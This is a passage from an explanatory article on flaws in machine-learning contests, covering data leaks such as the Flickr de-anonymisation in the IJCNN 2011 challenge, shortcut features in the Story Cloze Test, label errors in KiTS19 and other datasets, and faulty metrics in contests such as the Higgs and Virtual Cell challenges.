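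The organisers responded by publishing a second ranking for teams "not using future information". None of the overall top three were in the top three of this ranking. The separate ranking seems a reasonable compromise, since it credited teams that had attempted the intended task without punishing anyone for using data the organisers had supplied. But it relied heavily on trust, because every team had the same test file and nobody could tell from a team's predictions how it had made them.

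### Matching an anonymous network to a public one

The answers to the IJCNN 2011 Social Network Challenge were on a public website. Kaggle ran the contest for nine weeks from November 2010, and 119 teams tried to predict links between users of a social network. The organisers supplied a graph of 1.1 million users and 7.2 million links and replaced the users' names with random numbers. The test set had another 8,960 links, half of them real and half fake, and entrants had to estimate the probability that each was real.

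During the contest, entrants learned on the forum that the data came from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) describe in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* how they used this to win. They collected the links of about two million Flickr users and matched the numbered users in the contest data to real ones.

They began with the most popular users, because an account with a great many followers will stand out in any large sample of the network. Of the 30 most-followed users in the contest graph, 27 were also in the top 30 of the team's own data. To match them up, the team measured how much each pair of popular users had in common. If X and Y are the sets of people who link to two users, their cosine similarity is

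|X ∩ Y| / √(|X| · |Y|)

Two users who each have 100 followers and share 40 of them have a similarity of 0.4. A pair of users should have roughly the same similarity in both datasets, even though neither dataset is complete. The team matched ten users by comparing the two tables of similarities by eye.

An algorithm then extended the matches. It took an unmatched user in the contest graph and looked for a Flickr user whose neighbours were already matched to the contest user's neighbours. It accepted the best candidate if the two users had at least four pairs of matched neighbours and their similarity was at least 0.5 and at least 0.2 higher than the next-best candidate's. Each new match could be used to find more. After a few hours on a laptop, the program had matched about 120,000 users, and 99.3% of the matches were correct.

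A second pass with looser criteria focused on the users in the test set and identified about 80% of them. To look up a link, the team had to identify the users at both ends. It could do this for 64.7% of the test links, close to the square of 80%. For the final entry, the team kept only its more confident matches and used them to look up 57.0% of the test links. For another 18.7%, at least one of the users had several possible identities, but they all gave the same answer. The team predicted the remaining 24.3% with ordinary machine learning.

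The entry had an AUC of 0.981. The runner-up reached 0.969 by link prediction alone, which Narayanan and colleagues call extraordinary. Their own machine-learning model scored 0.953 on the whole test set, and that score was inflated because they had trained the model partly on answers they had looked up. Without the leak, they would almost certainly have finished behind the runner-up.

They told the organisers while the contest was still running, once they had a clear lead, and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and noted its novelty. The entrants said they wanted to draw attention to the risk, and they recommended that future contests restrict outside data. They doubted this would be enough, since a less scrupulous team could look up the answers, train an ordinary model on them and submit code that showed nothing unusual.

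Perlich considered this case less interesting than the patient IDs and closer to cheating, because a team that looks up the answers knows what it is doing. Most leaks are dangerous because nobody realises the model is relying on them. But the organisers made much the same mistake in both cases. Siemens assumed that a patient number carried no information, and the organisers of the network challenge assumed that removing the names was enough to hide the users. Reused data also caused problems in a 2025 contest on polymers.

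Some teams report the leaks they find. File sizes and dates, for example, can differ between classes if the organiser prepared the classes separately. KDnuggets describes a 2013 Kaggle contest in which a team reported such a leak, and the organisers paused the contest and redid the data. This was much better for the other entrants than learning about the leak from the winner's paper.

### Shortcuts and the Story Cloze Test

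A shortcut is a close relative of a leak, but it can consist entirely of information that the model is supposed to use.

The best-known example from a contest is the Story Cloze Test, the subject of a 2017 shared task for language researchers. A program read the first four sentences of a short story and chose between two endings. The organisers meant this to require common sense about how events unfold. Paid writers had written both endings, one sensible and one wrong.

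Roy Schwartz and colleagues at the University of Washington suspected that people write differently when asked for an ending that doesn't fit a story. They trained a simple classifier on the style of the endings, using features such as length and sequences of words and letters, without giving it the stories. It chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 58.5% for an early baseline that was given the stories. Adding a language model that took the story into account raised the score to 75.2%, the best in the shared task, so most of the accuracy that had looked like understanding of stories could be achieved from the endings alone.

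The classifier needed no forbidden information, since every entrant has to read the endings to choose between them. This would still count as leakage under the broader definition that Rosset and colleagues used in 2009, which covers any predictive information introduced by collecting and preparing the data. The distinction matters mostly for repairing the dataset. An organiser can often remove a leaking column, but the task requires endings, so someone has to write new ones. In 2018, Rishi Sharma and colleagues collected new endings with a procedure that reduced the differences in style. The model that had done best on the original data did markedly worse on theirs.

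Testing a model on only part of the input, as Schwartz and colleagues did, is an easy way to look for shortcuts. If a program can choose the right ending without the story, or predict cancer without the mammogram, the score doesn't measure what the organiser thinks it does.

### Leak or clever feature

Perlich thought contest entrants could fairly use anything in the dataset that the rules allowed, but acknowledged that many rivals probably saw using the patient ID as cheating. Both positions are understandable. The organiser supplied the ID and asked for the best score, but a team that had spent weeks on the images lost to one that had also studied how the patients were numbered.

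Rosset and colleagues are more cautious about whether the ID was a leak. They think it depends on why the groups of patients had different rates of cancer. If patients were in a group because they had cancer, as in a treatment centre, then the group is a consequence of the diagnosis and a model that uses it breaks the rule about time. If the groups were, say, regions where cancer is more or less common, then a doctor would know the region before making a diagnosis, and using it would be legitimate. Even then, they would rather give the model the region directly than have it infer the region from an ID number.

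The same feature can thus be a leak in one use and legitimate in another. In the invented example, a model that will only be used in the original screening clinic and the original ward could reasonably take into account where a patient is. It would be well calibrated in both places, but nearly useless to a doctor in the ward, who already knows that half of the patients there have cancer and wants to know which ones. No statistical test can settle whether a feature is legitimate, because the data don't record what the model is for. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, the documentation of a software tool, likewise leaves the question to people who know the field.

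An entrant can follow the rules and still earn a misleading score. The winners of the 2008 KDD Cup do not report breaking any rule, and their published account of what they did became one of the field's standard warnings about leakage. But their score was poor evidence of how well anyone could detect breast cancer from a mammogram.

Organisers could avoid much of the argument over leakage by stating before the contest who will use the model, when, and with what information. An entrant who found that patient ID numbers predict cancer could then check them against that description and report a fault if they would be of no use to a doctor.

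## Wrong labels found by entrants

Wrong labels in the training data usually make a model worse, because it learns from them, whereas a leak helps whoever finds it. A team that removes or corrects wrong labels can expect a slightly better model, so it has a reason to look for them but little reason to tell its rivals.

### The 2019 kidney tumour challenge

The 2019 Kidney and Kidney Tumor Segmentation Challenge (KiTS19) asked entrants for programs that outline the kidneys and their tumours in CT scans. Annotators label each scan by marking every voxel, a tiny block of the three-dimensional image, as kidney, tumour or background. They can therefore place an edge slightly wrong or mistake one structure for another.

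The organisers took some care over the labels. In the post-competition report, Heller, Isensee and colleagues (2019), in *The state of the art in kidney and kidney tumor segmentation*, explain that students drew the outlines under a clinician's supervision and several people refined each one in turn. Heller then checked the result against the radiology and pathology notes. The team later repeated the whole process on 30 scans to see how well the two versions agreed. It used the Dice coefficient, which was also the contest's metric. If P and T are the sets of voxels inside two outlines, the coefficient is

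2|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|)

and identical outlines score 1. The repeated labels scored 0.983 for kidneys and 0.923 for tumours.

The organisers released 210 labelled scans on 15 March 2019 and kept the labels of another 90 for the test. They gave entrants 20 days to inspect the training labels and suggest improvements. Entrants raised several important problems, and the organisers corrected a few outlines and some of the metadata. The organisers would make no more changes after 15 April.

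Entrants then found two more errors. In a GitHub thread titled *is this label correct? on case 00015*, an entrant posted a picture in which the region labelled as kidney extended well beyond the organ. Heller replied that the annotators had mistaken a collection of fluid in the spleen for a kidney cyst. In case 37, the organisers confirmed from the pathology report that a mass about 10 cm across should have been labelled as a tumour. Because of the freeze, both labels stayed wrong until the contest ended. Another entrant's query, about a benign cyst, was a false alarm.

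The winners, Isensee and Maier-Hein (2019), found more suspect labels by checking the training scans on which their own networks had the worst tumour scores. In cases 23, 68, 125 and 133, the networks' outlines differed from the labels. They felt they lacked the expertise to decide which was right, so they left these four scans out of the training data. According to their paper, *An attempt at beating the 3D U-Net*, they also replaced the labels for cases 15 and 37 with outlines drawn by earlier versions of their networks, although the organisers' report says they excluded those two cases. The rules allowed such changes to the training data, mainly because the organisers could not have enforced a ban.

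After the contest, Heller checked the four scans that a model-guided search had flagged and found that two of the labels were wrong. The annotators and the public review had both missed these errors. It is unclear how much the cleaning helped the winners, who beat the runner-up by 0.9123 to 0.9064. They did not report how their method performed on the original labels, and the confirmed errors affected under 2% of the training scans.

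The organisers concluded that the review should have been much longer, perhaps continuing until a month before they released the test images on 15 July. They also regretted reporting label errors only on GitHub, because word did not spread widely from there. A team that missed the thread would have trained on two labels that the organisers knew were wrong.

A longer review might not have been enough. Heller wrote in the thread that the vast majority of teams don't download the data until less than a month before the deadline, which was 29 July, so even a freeze in mid-June would have come before most of them had opened a scan. For the review period, n in the detection formula should therefore count only the few teams that started early, not all 106 that eventually submitted.

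For the next edition, the organisers labelled the training data in public. *The KiTS21 Challenge* (Heller, Isensee and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where anyone could follow the annotation of each scan and read the annotators' instructions. A medical trainee marked where each structure lay and placed pins along its intended edge, and then three laypeople traced it independently. Comparing the three tracings reveals accidental tracing errors, but it would not have revealed the error in case 15, because all three people would have followed the same pins around the fluid in the spleen. Someone has to question the trainee's interpretation to catch that kind of mistake, so it was useful to have experts review the pins and to let the public watch.

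The organisers eventually corrected all the errors they had confirmed in the 2019 data, but some researchers kept discarding the scans. *Unified Focal loss* (2021) excludes all six because of concern over their labels, leaving 204. *Understanding the Tricks of Deep Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* (2022) removes the same six, citing earlier studies as the reason. According to Heller, two of the six were labelled correctly from the start.

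### Checking labels against a model

Isensee and Maier-Hein's search was a version of a method that many teams use. Teams look for wrong labels with cross-validation, because a large network trained on all the data can memorise a wrong label and then repeat it. They divide the training data into, say, five parts, train on four and predict the fifth, and repeat this until every example has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. They then rank the examples by how confidently the prediction contradicts the label, and someone rechecks them from the top.

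This leaves open how far down the list to go. Raw probabilities can also mislead, since a network may be systematically more confident about some classes than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, deal with both problems by giving each class its own threshold. The procedure has five steps:

1. Use cross-validation to get a probability for every class on every example.
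2. For each class, average the probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. If the chosen class differs from the label, mark the example as a suspect.
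5. Rank the suspects by margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. The most negative margin comes first.

Here is an invented example with six brain scans.

| Scan | Label | Probability of "abnormal" | Probability of "normal" | Class chosen in step 3 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Abnormal | 0.95 | 0.05 | Abnormal | 0.90 |
| 2 | Abnormal | 0.90 | 0.10 | Abnormal | 0.80 |
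| 3 | Abnormal | 0.10 | 0.90 | Normal (suspect) | −0.80 |
| 4 | Normal | 0.05 | 0.95 | Normal | 0.90 |
| 5 | Normal | 0.60 | 0.40 | None | −0.20 |
| 6 | Normal | 0.85 | 0.15 | Abnormal (suspect) | −0.70 |

The threshold for "abnormal" is the average of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, or 0.65. The threshold for "normal" is the average of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.15, or 0.50. The method flags scans 3 and 6, and a reader should recheck scan 3 first. Scan 5 is labeled "normal" and the model gives it a 0.60 probability of being abnormal, but this is below the 0.65 threshold, so the method does not flag it. A simpler rule that flagged every disagreement between model and label would have sent the reader three scans instead of two.

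The counts also give an estimate of how many labels are wrong. Of the three scans labelled "abnormal", the method assigns one to "normal". Of the three labelled "normal", it assigns one to each class and leaves one out, so it scales each count up to 1.5 to total three. The estimate is therefore 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 wrong labels out of six. Six scans are too few for a reliable estimate, but with thousands of examples it is a useful guide to how many labels to recheck.

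Northcutt and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. The model's probabilities can be inaccurate, as long as they stay on the right side of the thresholds. The proof also assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class, which is more doubtful. Under this assumption, an annotator can confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but a blurred leopard is no more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. In medical images, annotators probably make most of their mistakes on the hard cases, and models tend to be unsure about those too.

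### How many labels are wrong

In 2021, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag likely label errors in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They showed the flagged examples to paid workers on Mechanical Turk, five per example, and counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. Here are the results for six of the ten datasets.

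| Dataset | Suspects checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated share of all labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 (15%) | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 (20%) | 0.54% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 (75%) | 10.12% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 (55%) | 2.90% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 (90%) | 1.35% |

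The average error rate over all ten datasets was 3.3%. This is a lower bound under the study's definition of an error, because the workers checked only the labels that the algorithm had flagged. On average, they confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as errors, similar to the two out of four in KiTS19. A team that deleted every flagged label without checking would therefore discard about as many correct labels as wrong ones, and mostly correct ones on the cleanest datasets.

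The count of 2,916 errors in ImageNet also uses a fairly broad definition of an error. A majority of workers agreed on a different label for only 1,428 of these images. In 597 others they saw both the object named by the original label and the one the algorithm proposed, and in most of the rest they could not agree. Some label problems come from the list of classes. The 2019 paper on confident learning points out that ImageNet has two classes for the same kind of swimsuit, so no annotator could label those pictures consistently.

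Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the ranking of 34 standard models. But on just the examples whose labels Northcutt and colleagues had corrected, the models that had done best with the original labels did worst with the new ones. The larger models had apparently learned the annotators' habitual mistakes. In a dataset with more errors, this could change the ranking. The researchers calculate that ResNet-18, a small network, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled ImageNet examples rose by 6%.

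It is harder to say how many errors such methods miss. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) compared the CIFAR-10 images that confident learning flagged as possibly mislabeled with those that people found doubtful, and reported that the two sets did not match well. In later work on KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for self-driving cars, existing methods missed up to 66% of the errors in the pedestrian labels.

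### Relabelling by the crowd

In some contests, entrants have shared their corrections. The 2018 Data Science Bowl, a Kaggle contest, asked for programs that outline cell nuclei in microscope images. Caicedo, Goodman and colleagues (2019), in *Nucleus segmentation across imaging experiments*, report that 3,891 teams entered the first stage. Biologists at the Broad Institute had outlined 29,464 nuclei in the training images. To save time, they sometimes used a tool that divided each image into small patches, which they coloured in. The edges of the patches did not always follow the edges of the nuclei. For the test images, the biologists drew every outline pixel by pixel.

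Entrants noticed problems with the training labels and discussed them in a Kaggle thread on data quality. One of them, Konstantin Lopuhin, collected the fixes in a public repository. In *data science bowl 2018*, the user mirzaevinom reports noticing faulty outlines and then training on Lopuhin's version. The notes to another entry, *kaggle ds bowl 2018 baseline*, thank Lopuhin for "bringing all the fixes to one place". Sharing made sense even in a contest with large prizes, because redrawing hundreds of nuclei is tedious and a team that contributed a few corrections got everyone else's in return.

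The Broad Institute's *Kaggle 2018 Data Science Bowl* page, where researchers download the data, links to two repositories of improved labels, but the main files still contain the original mistakes. The institute says it would welcome a new version if someone submits one.

No repository could have settled every disagreement, because past a certain point an entrant who corrects an edge is only replacing one person's judgement with another's. When Caicedo and colleagues asked another annotator to outline some of the test images, the best model agreed with each annotator about the edges more often than the annotators agreed with each other.

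Judgement mattered even more in PANDA, a 2020 Kaggle contest on grading prostate cancer. Pathologists grade a biopsy by how abnormal the tissue looks, and they often disagree. Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer*, explain that the 10,616 training labels came from routine reports or a single specialist, because a panel could not have graded so many biopsies. Panels of three or four specialists graded the 545 biopsies that decided the ranking. Entrants therefore trained their models on noisier labels than those used for scoring.

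Several of the leading teams in the field of 1,010 automated the cleaning of labels. They trained a model, found the biopsies whose grades were far from its predictions, and removed or relabelled them. They then retrained on the cleaned data and repeated the process, removing more as the model improved. This suited the contest because a model gained nothing by reproducing one pathologist's idiosyncrasies. The contribution of the cleaning is hard to determine because the same teams also averaged the predictions of many models.

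Repeated cleaning is risky because the model's own predictions determine which labels it is trained on next. If it misclassifies a rare form of cancer, cleaning will remove the correct labels for that form, and training without them will make the model more confident in its mistake. In PANDA, the panels' grades gave some protection, since bad cleaning would have lowered a team's score against them.

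Researchers who reuse a cleaned list have less protection against discarding correct labels. According to its documentation, a later benchmark, *PANDA (Prostate cANcer graDe Assessment)*, follows the contest's sixth-placed team in excluding about 10% of the biopsies as noisy, then splits the remaining 9,555 at random. If some of the excluded biopsies were correctly labelled but difficult, the benchmark is easier than the real task. For *PANDA-PLUS*, experts took the slower approach of annotating 546 of the images again in finer detail.

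### Errors that a simple check can find

Entrants can find many wrong labels without training a model. In a 2021 contest on recognising relatives from photographs, an entrant noticed that the training file listed the same two people as both sisters and brothers. Another file listed both as male. The organisers could have checked for such contradictions before launch. In the forum thread *Training/Validation label inconsistencies*, the entrant reports that a script to remove them cut the training pairs from 264,000 to 205,000.

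Other errors surface because a team uses the data in an unusual way. On *The 1st Large-scale Video Object Segmentation Challenge Forum*, an entrant described thousands of tiny stray marks in the labels, far from the objects they belonged to. A few stray pixels hardly affect the standard method, which learns from the whole outline, so teams using it might never have noticed them. But this entrant's program drew a box around each labelled object, and one distant pixel could stretch the box across the image. The entrant posted a script that deleted any fragment below a certain size.

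How organisers respond depends partly on how specific the report is. In a 2022 contest on outlining cells, entrants questioned the labels, and an organiser replied that the team had rechecked them and found no problem. An entrant then named image 686, whose label seemed to belong to a different picture, and two days later the organiser apologised and replaced it (*Some question about labels*, 2022). In a 2024 contest, hebingdou gave the organisers the names of 15 faulty files (*Problems such as inconsistencies or errors in the training data*, 2024).

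PANORAMA, a 2024 contest on detecting pancreatic cancer in CT scans, handled corrections more flexibly than KiTS19. The organisers kept the labels in a public repository and updated them as reports came in. In June, 坤坤kk (2024) pointed out in *label problem* that some scans contained a category the rules did not mention, and the organisers promised to fix them. The thread *label discrepancies* (2024) records corrections to three more scans in August and another in October. Entrants got better labels, but teams that downloaded the data in different months may have trained on different versions.

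### Wrong labels in the hidden test set

Entrants can do very little about wrong labels in the private test set, because they never see them.

Even one wrong label can change a competition's ranking. In KiTS19, the final score was the average of the kidney and tumour scores over 90 scans. If the label for one scan marks the wrong mass as the tumour, a program that outlines the real tumour gets a tumour score of zero for that scan, and its final score drops by as much as 1/180, or 0.0056. The winners led by 0.0059, and only 0.0001 separated third place from fourth. The order stays the same if all the leading programs find the real tumour, because they all lose about the same amount, but it can change if they disagree about that scan.

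After the deadline, the organiser has the labels and every team's predictions, and can look for examples where good systems agree with each other but not with the label. Isensee suggested a similar check for the KiTS19 training data. He offered his cross-validation predictions and proposed that the organisers ask other teams for theirs, to find the scans on which many teams had done badly.

Suppose that 2% of the test labels are wrong, and that a good system rejects 90% of the wrong labels and 10% of the correct ones. If one system rejects a label, the probability that the label is wrong is

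0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 16%

If three systems reject it and they make their mistakes independently, the probability rises to 94%.

Systems tend to fail on the same examples. Suppose that 5% of the correctly labelled examples are so hard that every system gets them wrong. Even if a hundred systems all reject a label, the probability that it is wrong is then at most about 29%. In one KiTS19 test scan, all of the top five teams and most of the others missed the tumour, but the label was right. The patient also had a cyst, which the programs consistently mistook for the tumour. The 41 scans that all three DaT winners misclassified could also be hard examples with correct labels.

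Agreement among entrants is better evidence of a wrong label when their systems differ. In KiTS21, most of the teams in the top half of the leaderboard built on the same software, nnU-Net, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independently built systems. The KiTS21 report groups the test scans by how well each team did on them. Nearly every team did badly on one group of three scans, and the few that did well were not necessarily near the top of the leaderboard. If those few teams used different methods from the rest, their success suggests that the labels were right and the scans were hard for the usual method.

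Comparing submissions can miss labeling errors. If annotators make the same mistake in the training and test data, the models learn it and agree with the wrong label, as the larger networks tended to do on ImageNet. The comparison works best for isolated errors, such as a swapped report or an outline around the wrong mass.

A shortlist of suspect labels is useful only if someone can find the right answers. The experts in the GEMS contest will review the submissions before revising the fracture labels, but they may have little new evidence about what lies underground. Heller could settle the question about case 37 because the hospital had a pathology report on the tumour.

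Experimenters can sometimes use entries to find wrong labels in CASP, the protein-structure contest held every two years since 1994. Entrants predict a protein's shape from its sequence, and the organisers compare the predictions with experimentally determined structures, which can contain mistakes. In the 2020 round, predictions from DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 helped experimenters improve a structure they had already solved. The experimenters could test the predictions against their own measurements, so they did not need many systems to agree.

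## Faulty metrics and scoring code

A contest with correct labels and no leaks can still rank its entrants badly. The metric may reward the wrong thing, or it may be so unstable that the order at the top depends on chance. The scoring code may also compute something different from the metric. Organisers can usually fix the code and re-score every entry, but changing the metric changes the goal entrants have been working towards for weeks.

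### An average dominated by one set of images

In the Global Wheat Challenge 2020, a three-month Kaggle contest, up to 2,245 competitors wrote programs to find the heads of wheat plants in photographs of fields and draw a box around each one. The organisers wanted a program that would work anywhere, so they took the training images from Europe and North America and the test images from Asia and Australia.

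David, Ogidi and colleagues (2021), in *Global Wheat Challenge 2020*, the post-competition report, explain the metric. A predicted box matches a labelled one if their intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together, exceeds a threshold. If TP is the number of matched boxes, FP the number of predicted boxes that match nothing and FN the number of wheat heads the program missed, the score for one image is

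TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Kaggle averaged the score over six thresholds from 0.50 to 0.75, and then over all the test images. About three quarters of those images came from a single Tokyo collection, so that collection had about three quarters of the weight in the final score. David and colleagues proposed averaging within each collection first and then across collections.

An invented contest with images from three sites shows how much this can matter.

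| | Site 1 (80 images) | Site 2 (10 images) | Site 3 (10 images) | Average over images | Average over sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.640 | 0.50 |
| System Y | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.616 | 0.61 |

System X wins on the average over images because it is better at the site with the most photographs. System Y wins on the average over sites and is the better choice for a farm unlike any of the three. X is still the better choice for someone who works only at site 1.

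David and colleagues re-scored a sample of the wheat entries with the new average on a corrected test set. The runner-up moved up to first and the winner dropped to third. The entry that had finished ninth came second, and the one that had finished third fell below 100th.

Some of this movement had other causes. Competitors had reported labelling errors, which the organisers corrected after the contest. Kaggle's scoring code was also not open, so David and colleagues had to write their own version, which gave similar but not identical scores. Only 0.0058 had separated first place from third, so small differences could change the order. This makes it hard to tell how far the ranks would have moved if only the average had changed.

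The new average would give a test collection of 20 images as much weight as the Tokyo collection of 994, so a few awkward photographs in the smaller one could noticeably change a team's score. David and colleagues recommend using at least 10 to 15 contrasting collections, which would reduce the influence of each.

The choice of average can also affect what researchers conclude about methods. Many entrants used Cutmix, which pastes part of one training image into another. When David and colleagues added it to a model that already used simpler alterations, the average over images fell from 0.704 to 0.686, while the average over collections rose slightly, from 0.498 to 0.501.

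They then tested the re-ranked winner on photographs from new places. It beat their reference method by 0.05 on average but did better on only 16 of 27 collections, so the contest's solution was less general than it appeared from the leaderboard.

Entrants found the labelling errors, but David and colleagues present the problem with the average as the result of their own analysis. Entrants had little reason to look for it, because they were competing on the published formula and a team that did well on the Tokyo images would have been worse off if it had complained. The organisers planned to average across collections in the 2021 contest.

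### The Higgs challenge and its unstable score

The 2014 Higgs Boson Machine Learning Challenge drew nearly 2,000 participants to Kaggle. Each example, called an event, was a simulated collision between protons. Entrants had to select the events in which a Higgs boson had decayed into two tau particles (the signal) and reject those that only looked similar (the background).

Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin (2020), in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets*, give the metric, the approximate median significance. It estimates by how many standard deviations the signal would stand out in a real experiment:

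√(2[(s + b + 10) ln(1 + s/(b + 10)) − s])

Each event has a weight, which scales the simulation to the number of such events physicists would expect in the 2012 data. The formula uses only the events the entrant selects. The total weight of the signal events among them is s, and the total weight of the background events is b. When b is much larger than s, the score is close to s/√b.

The organisers added the 10 because the score becomes very erratic when b is small. Suppose an entrant selects so strictly that s = 5 and b = 0.1. Without the 10, the score would be 5.5, and one more background event with a weight of 0.9 would lower it to 3.4. With the 10, the same event lowers the score only from 1.46 to 1.41, and the entrant gains much less from a tiny selection that happens to contain almost no background.

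The 10 has little effect on larger selections. With s = 210 and b = 3,000, the score is 3.78, close to the winner's 3.81. Four extra background events with a weight of 5 each would lower it to 3.77. An AUC, which uses every event, would hardly change if a program misranked four events out of hundreds of thousands. The significance score depends much more on the few events near the edge of the selection, and the top ten teams' scores were close together.

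Lubos Motl's Team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one. The team said it had "played" the public leaderboard by adjusting its settings semi-automatically to raise its score, a practice related to learning hidden labels from scores. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin describe a sharp peak in the team's public score at one selection size, with no matching peak in the private data. The team had apparently tuned its selection to chance features of the public test set.

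The winner, Gabor Melis, used a group of neural networks but credited his advantage to careful nested cross-validation, which means choosing settings on one part of the training data and measuring the result on another part not used to choose them. These measurements were a more reliable guide for him than small gains on the leaderboard.

Later studies checked the ranking with a bootstrap, which makes many alternative test sets by drawing events at random from the original, repeating some and leaving out others. They then ranked the teams on each set. Melis was clearly first. Second and third place could easily have been swapped, but both were clearly ahead of fourth. The metric was therefore stable enough to identify the winner, and the organisers could have reported the next two as a tie.

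Researchers who reused the data made further mistakes with the weights. Some tested their models on half of the events without doubling the weights, which halves both s and b and lowers the score by a factor of √2, so a model that should score 3.81 gets about 2.69. Others gave their models the weight as an input and got extremely good results, because an event's weight almost always reveals whether it is signal or background. The documentation warned against both mistakes. Rousseau and Ustyuzhanin suggest, perhaps only half-jokingly, that the column should have been called "weight_DO_NOT_USE_IN_TRAINING".

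### The length error in the lesion challenge

Entrants to the Universal Lesion Segmentation Challenge of 2023–24 (ULS23) wrote programs that outline a tumour or other lesion in a CT scan after a radiologist clicks on it. *The ULS23 Challenge* (de Grauw, Scholten and colleagues, 2024) describes a score with four parts. The Dice coefficient counted for 80%, and consistency between outlines from different clicks on the same lesion counted for 10%. Errors in the lesion's long and short diameters, which doctors use to follow a tumour over time, counted for 5% each.

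The organisers opened a practice leaderboard and published the scoring code on 1 February 2024, according to ULS23's *Announcements* (2023). On 20 February, MJJdG (2024) announced in *Important Updates 20/02/24* that the organisers had corrected or removed some faulty training annotations, mostly in the bone scans and an older liver dataset, LiTS, and had fixed an error in the code for the diameters.

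The corrected code uses a symmetric percentage error. If p is the predicted diameter and t the true one, the error is

|p − t| / (p + t)

For a lesion 20 mm across, the new calculation gives predictions of 40 mm and 10 mm the same error, 0.33. An ordinary percentage error, |p − t|/t, would be 1.0 for the 40 mm prediction and 0.5 for the 10 mm one, so it would favour programs that draw lesions too small. MJJdG did not give the old calculation but wrote that the new one no longer favoured predictions in either direction. This is true when predictions are too large or too small by the same factor, but not when they are off by the same number of millimetres, since a prediction 10 mm too long has an error of 0.20 and one 10 mm too short has an error of 0.33.

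The scoring code now assigns the maximum error of 1 to any lesion for which the program predicts nothing. If the code left these lesions out, a program could improve its average by skipping the difficult ones.

The organisers appear to have noticed both faults themselves. MJJdG wrote "we have identified" about the annotations and credited no entrant with either discovery. An entrant may still have prompted the repair, because the scoring code had been public for 19 days and ULS23's *Repository for the Universal Lesion Segmentation Challenge '23* invited users to report problems with images and masks. But the announcement does not support crediting entrants. The error did not affect the final ranking, because the organisers re-scored the practice entries and submissions to the final test opened only on 17 March.

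The published description of the score contains another mistake. De Grauw and colleagues print a formula that adds the two diameter errors to the Dice and consistency scores, so a program would score higher for measuring less accurately. Their baseline had a Dice score of 0.703, diameter errors of 0.112 and 0.120, and a consistency of 0.787. The printed formula gives 0.653, but they report 0.729, which matches a formula that uses one minus each error. The mistake is apparently only in the printed formula and not in the code, so anyone who rebuilt the metric from the paper would get different scores.

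### Scoring errors that entrants reported

In some other contests, entrants clearly found the error first. In a 2023 contest on dental X-rays, each team's final rank depended on its average position across 17 metrics. Janez (2023), in *Error in Mean Position Calculation on Final Leaderboard*, pointed out that the calculation left out one metric and seemed to count two others twice. Anyone could have checked the calculation using the leaderboard and a spreadsheet, and a team that had lost places had a good reason to do so.

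In *broken metric, no one cares*, abhishek (2024) reported that scores in a 2024 contest on judging the quality of photographs changed with the order in which entrants listed the images. The organisers explained that the platform worked that way, kept the code and added a warning to the submission page. Entrants who read the warning could avoid the problem, but a good model could still get a poor score because of how someone had sorted a file.

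Publishing the scoring code makes such errors easier to find, provided that the platform runs the same code. In one medical-imaging contest, an entrant noticed that a published function scored the whole image instead of the region that the organisers had marked. The organisers confirmed the mistake but explained that they had written this function only to make the metrics readable. The official code that ranked the entries was separate and did not contain the error.

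Small scoring discrepancies can change rankings when teams are close. In *Re-evaluation Past Submission Request, and Score Calculation*, marwankefah (2023) asked organisers to re-score earlier entries after finding differences of up to 0.002 in an updated version of their code, and argued that even 0.0002 could affect the top ranks.

### Exaggerated predictions in the Virtual Cell Challenge

The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, ran the first Virtual Cell Challenge in 2025. More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions of how human stem cells would respond when researchers suppressed a particular gene (a knockdown). Each prediction covered the activity of about 18,000 genes.

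Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* explains the three metrics. The differential expression score measured whether a model identified the genes that became more or less active. The mean absolute error (MAE) was the average error over all genes. The perturbation discrimination score (PDS) measured whether a model could distinguish the knockdowns. For each knockdown, the scoring code computed the distance from the predicted effect to the true effect of every knockdown, adding up the absolute differences over the genes. The model scored 1 if that knockdown's true effect was the nearest, 0 if it was the furthest, and about 0.5 for guessing.

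Entrants discovered that they could raise the PDS by exaggerating their predictions. In an invented example with two genes, the true changes are (4, 0) for knockdown A and (0, 1) for knockdown B, and the model has to predict the changes for A.

| Prediction for A | Distance to A | Distance to B | Nearest | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | B (wrong) | 1.5 |
| (10, 0), the same multiplied by ten | 6 | 11 | A (right) | 3 |
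| (0, 0), no change | 4 | 1 | B (wrong) | 2 |

The first prediction has the right direction but too small a magnitude, so it lies closer to B, whose effect is small. Multiplying the prediction by ten adds no biological information but gives the model a perfect discrimination score.

The third-placed team worked out why. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, multiply a prediction p by a constant c and let c grow. For a gene j with a true change of Δ, the absolute difference eventually becomes

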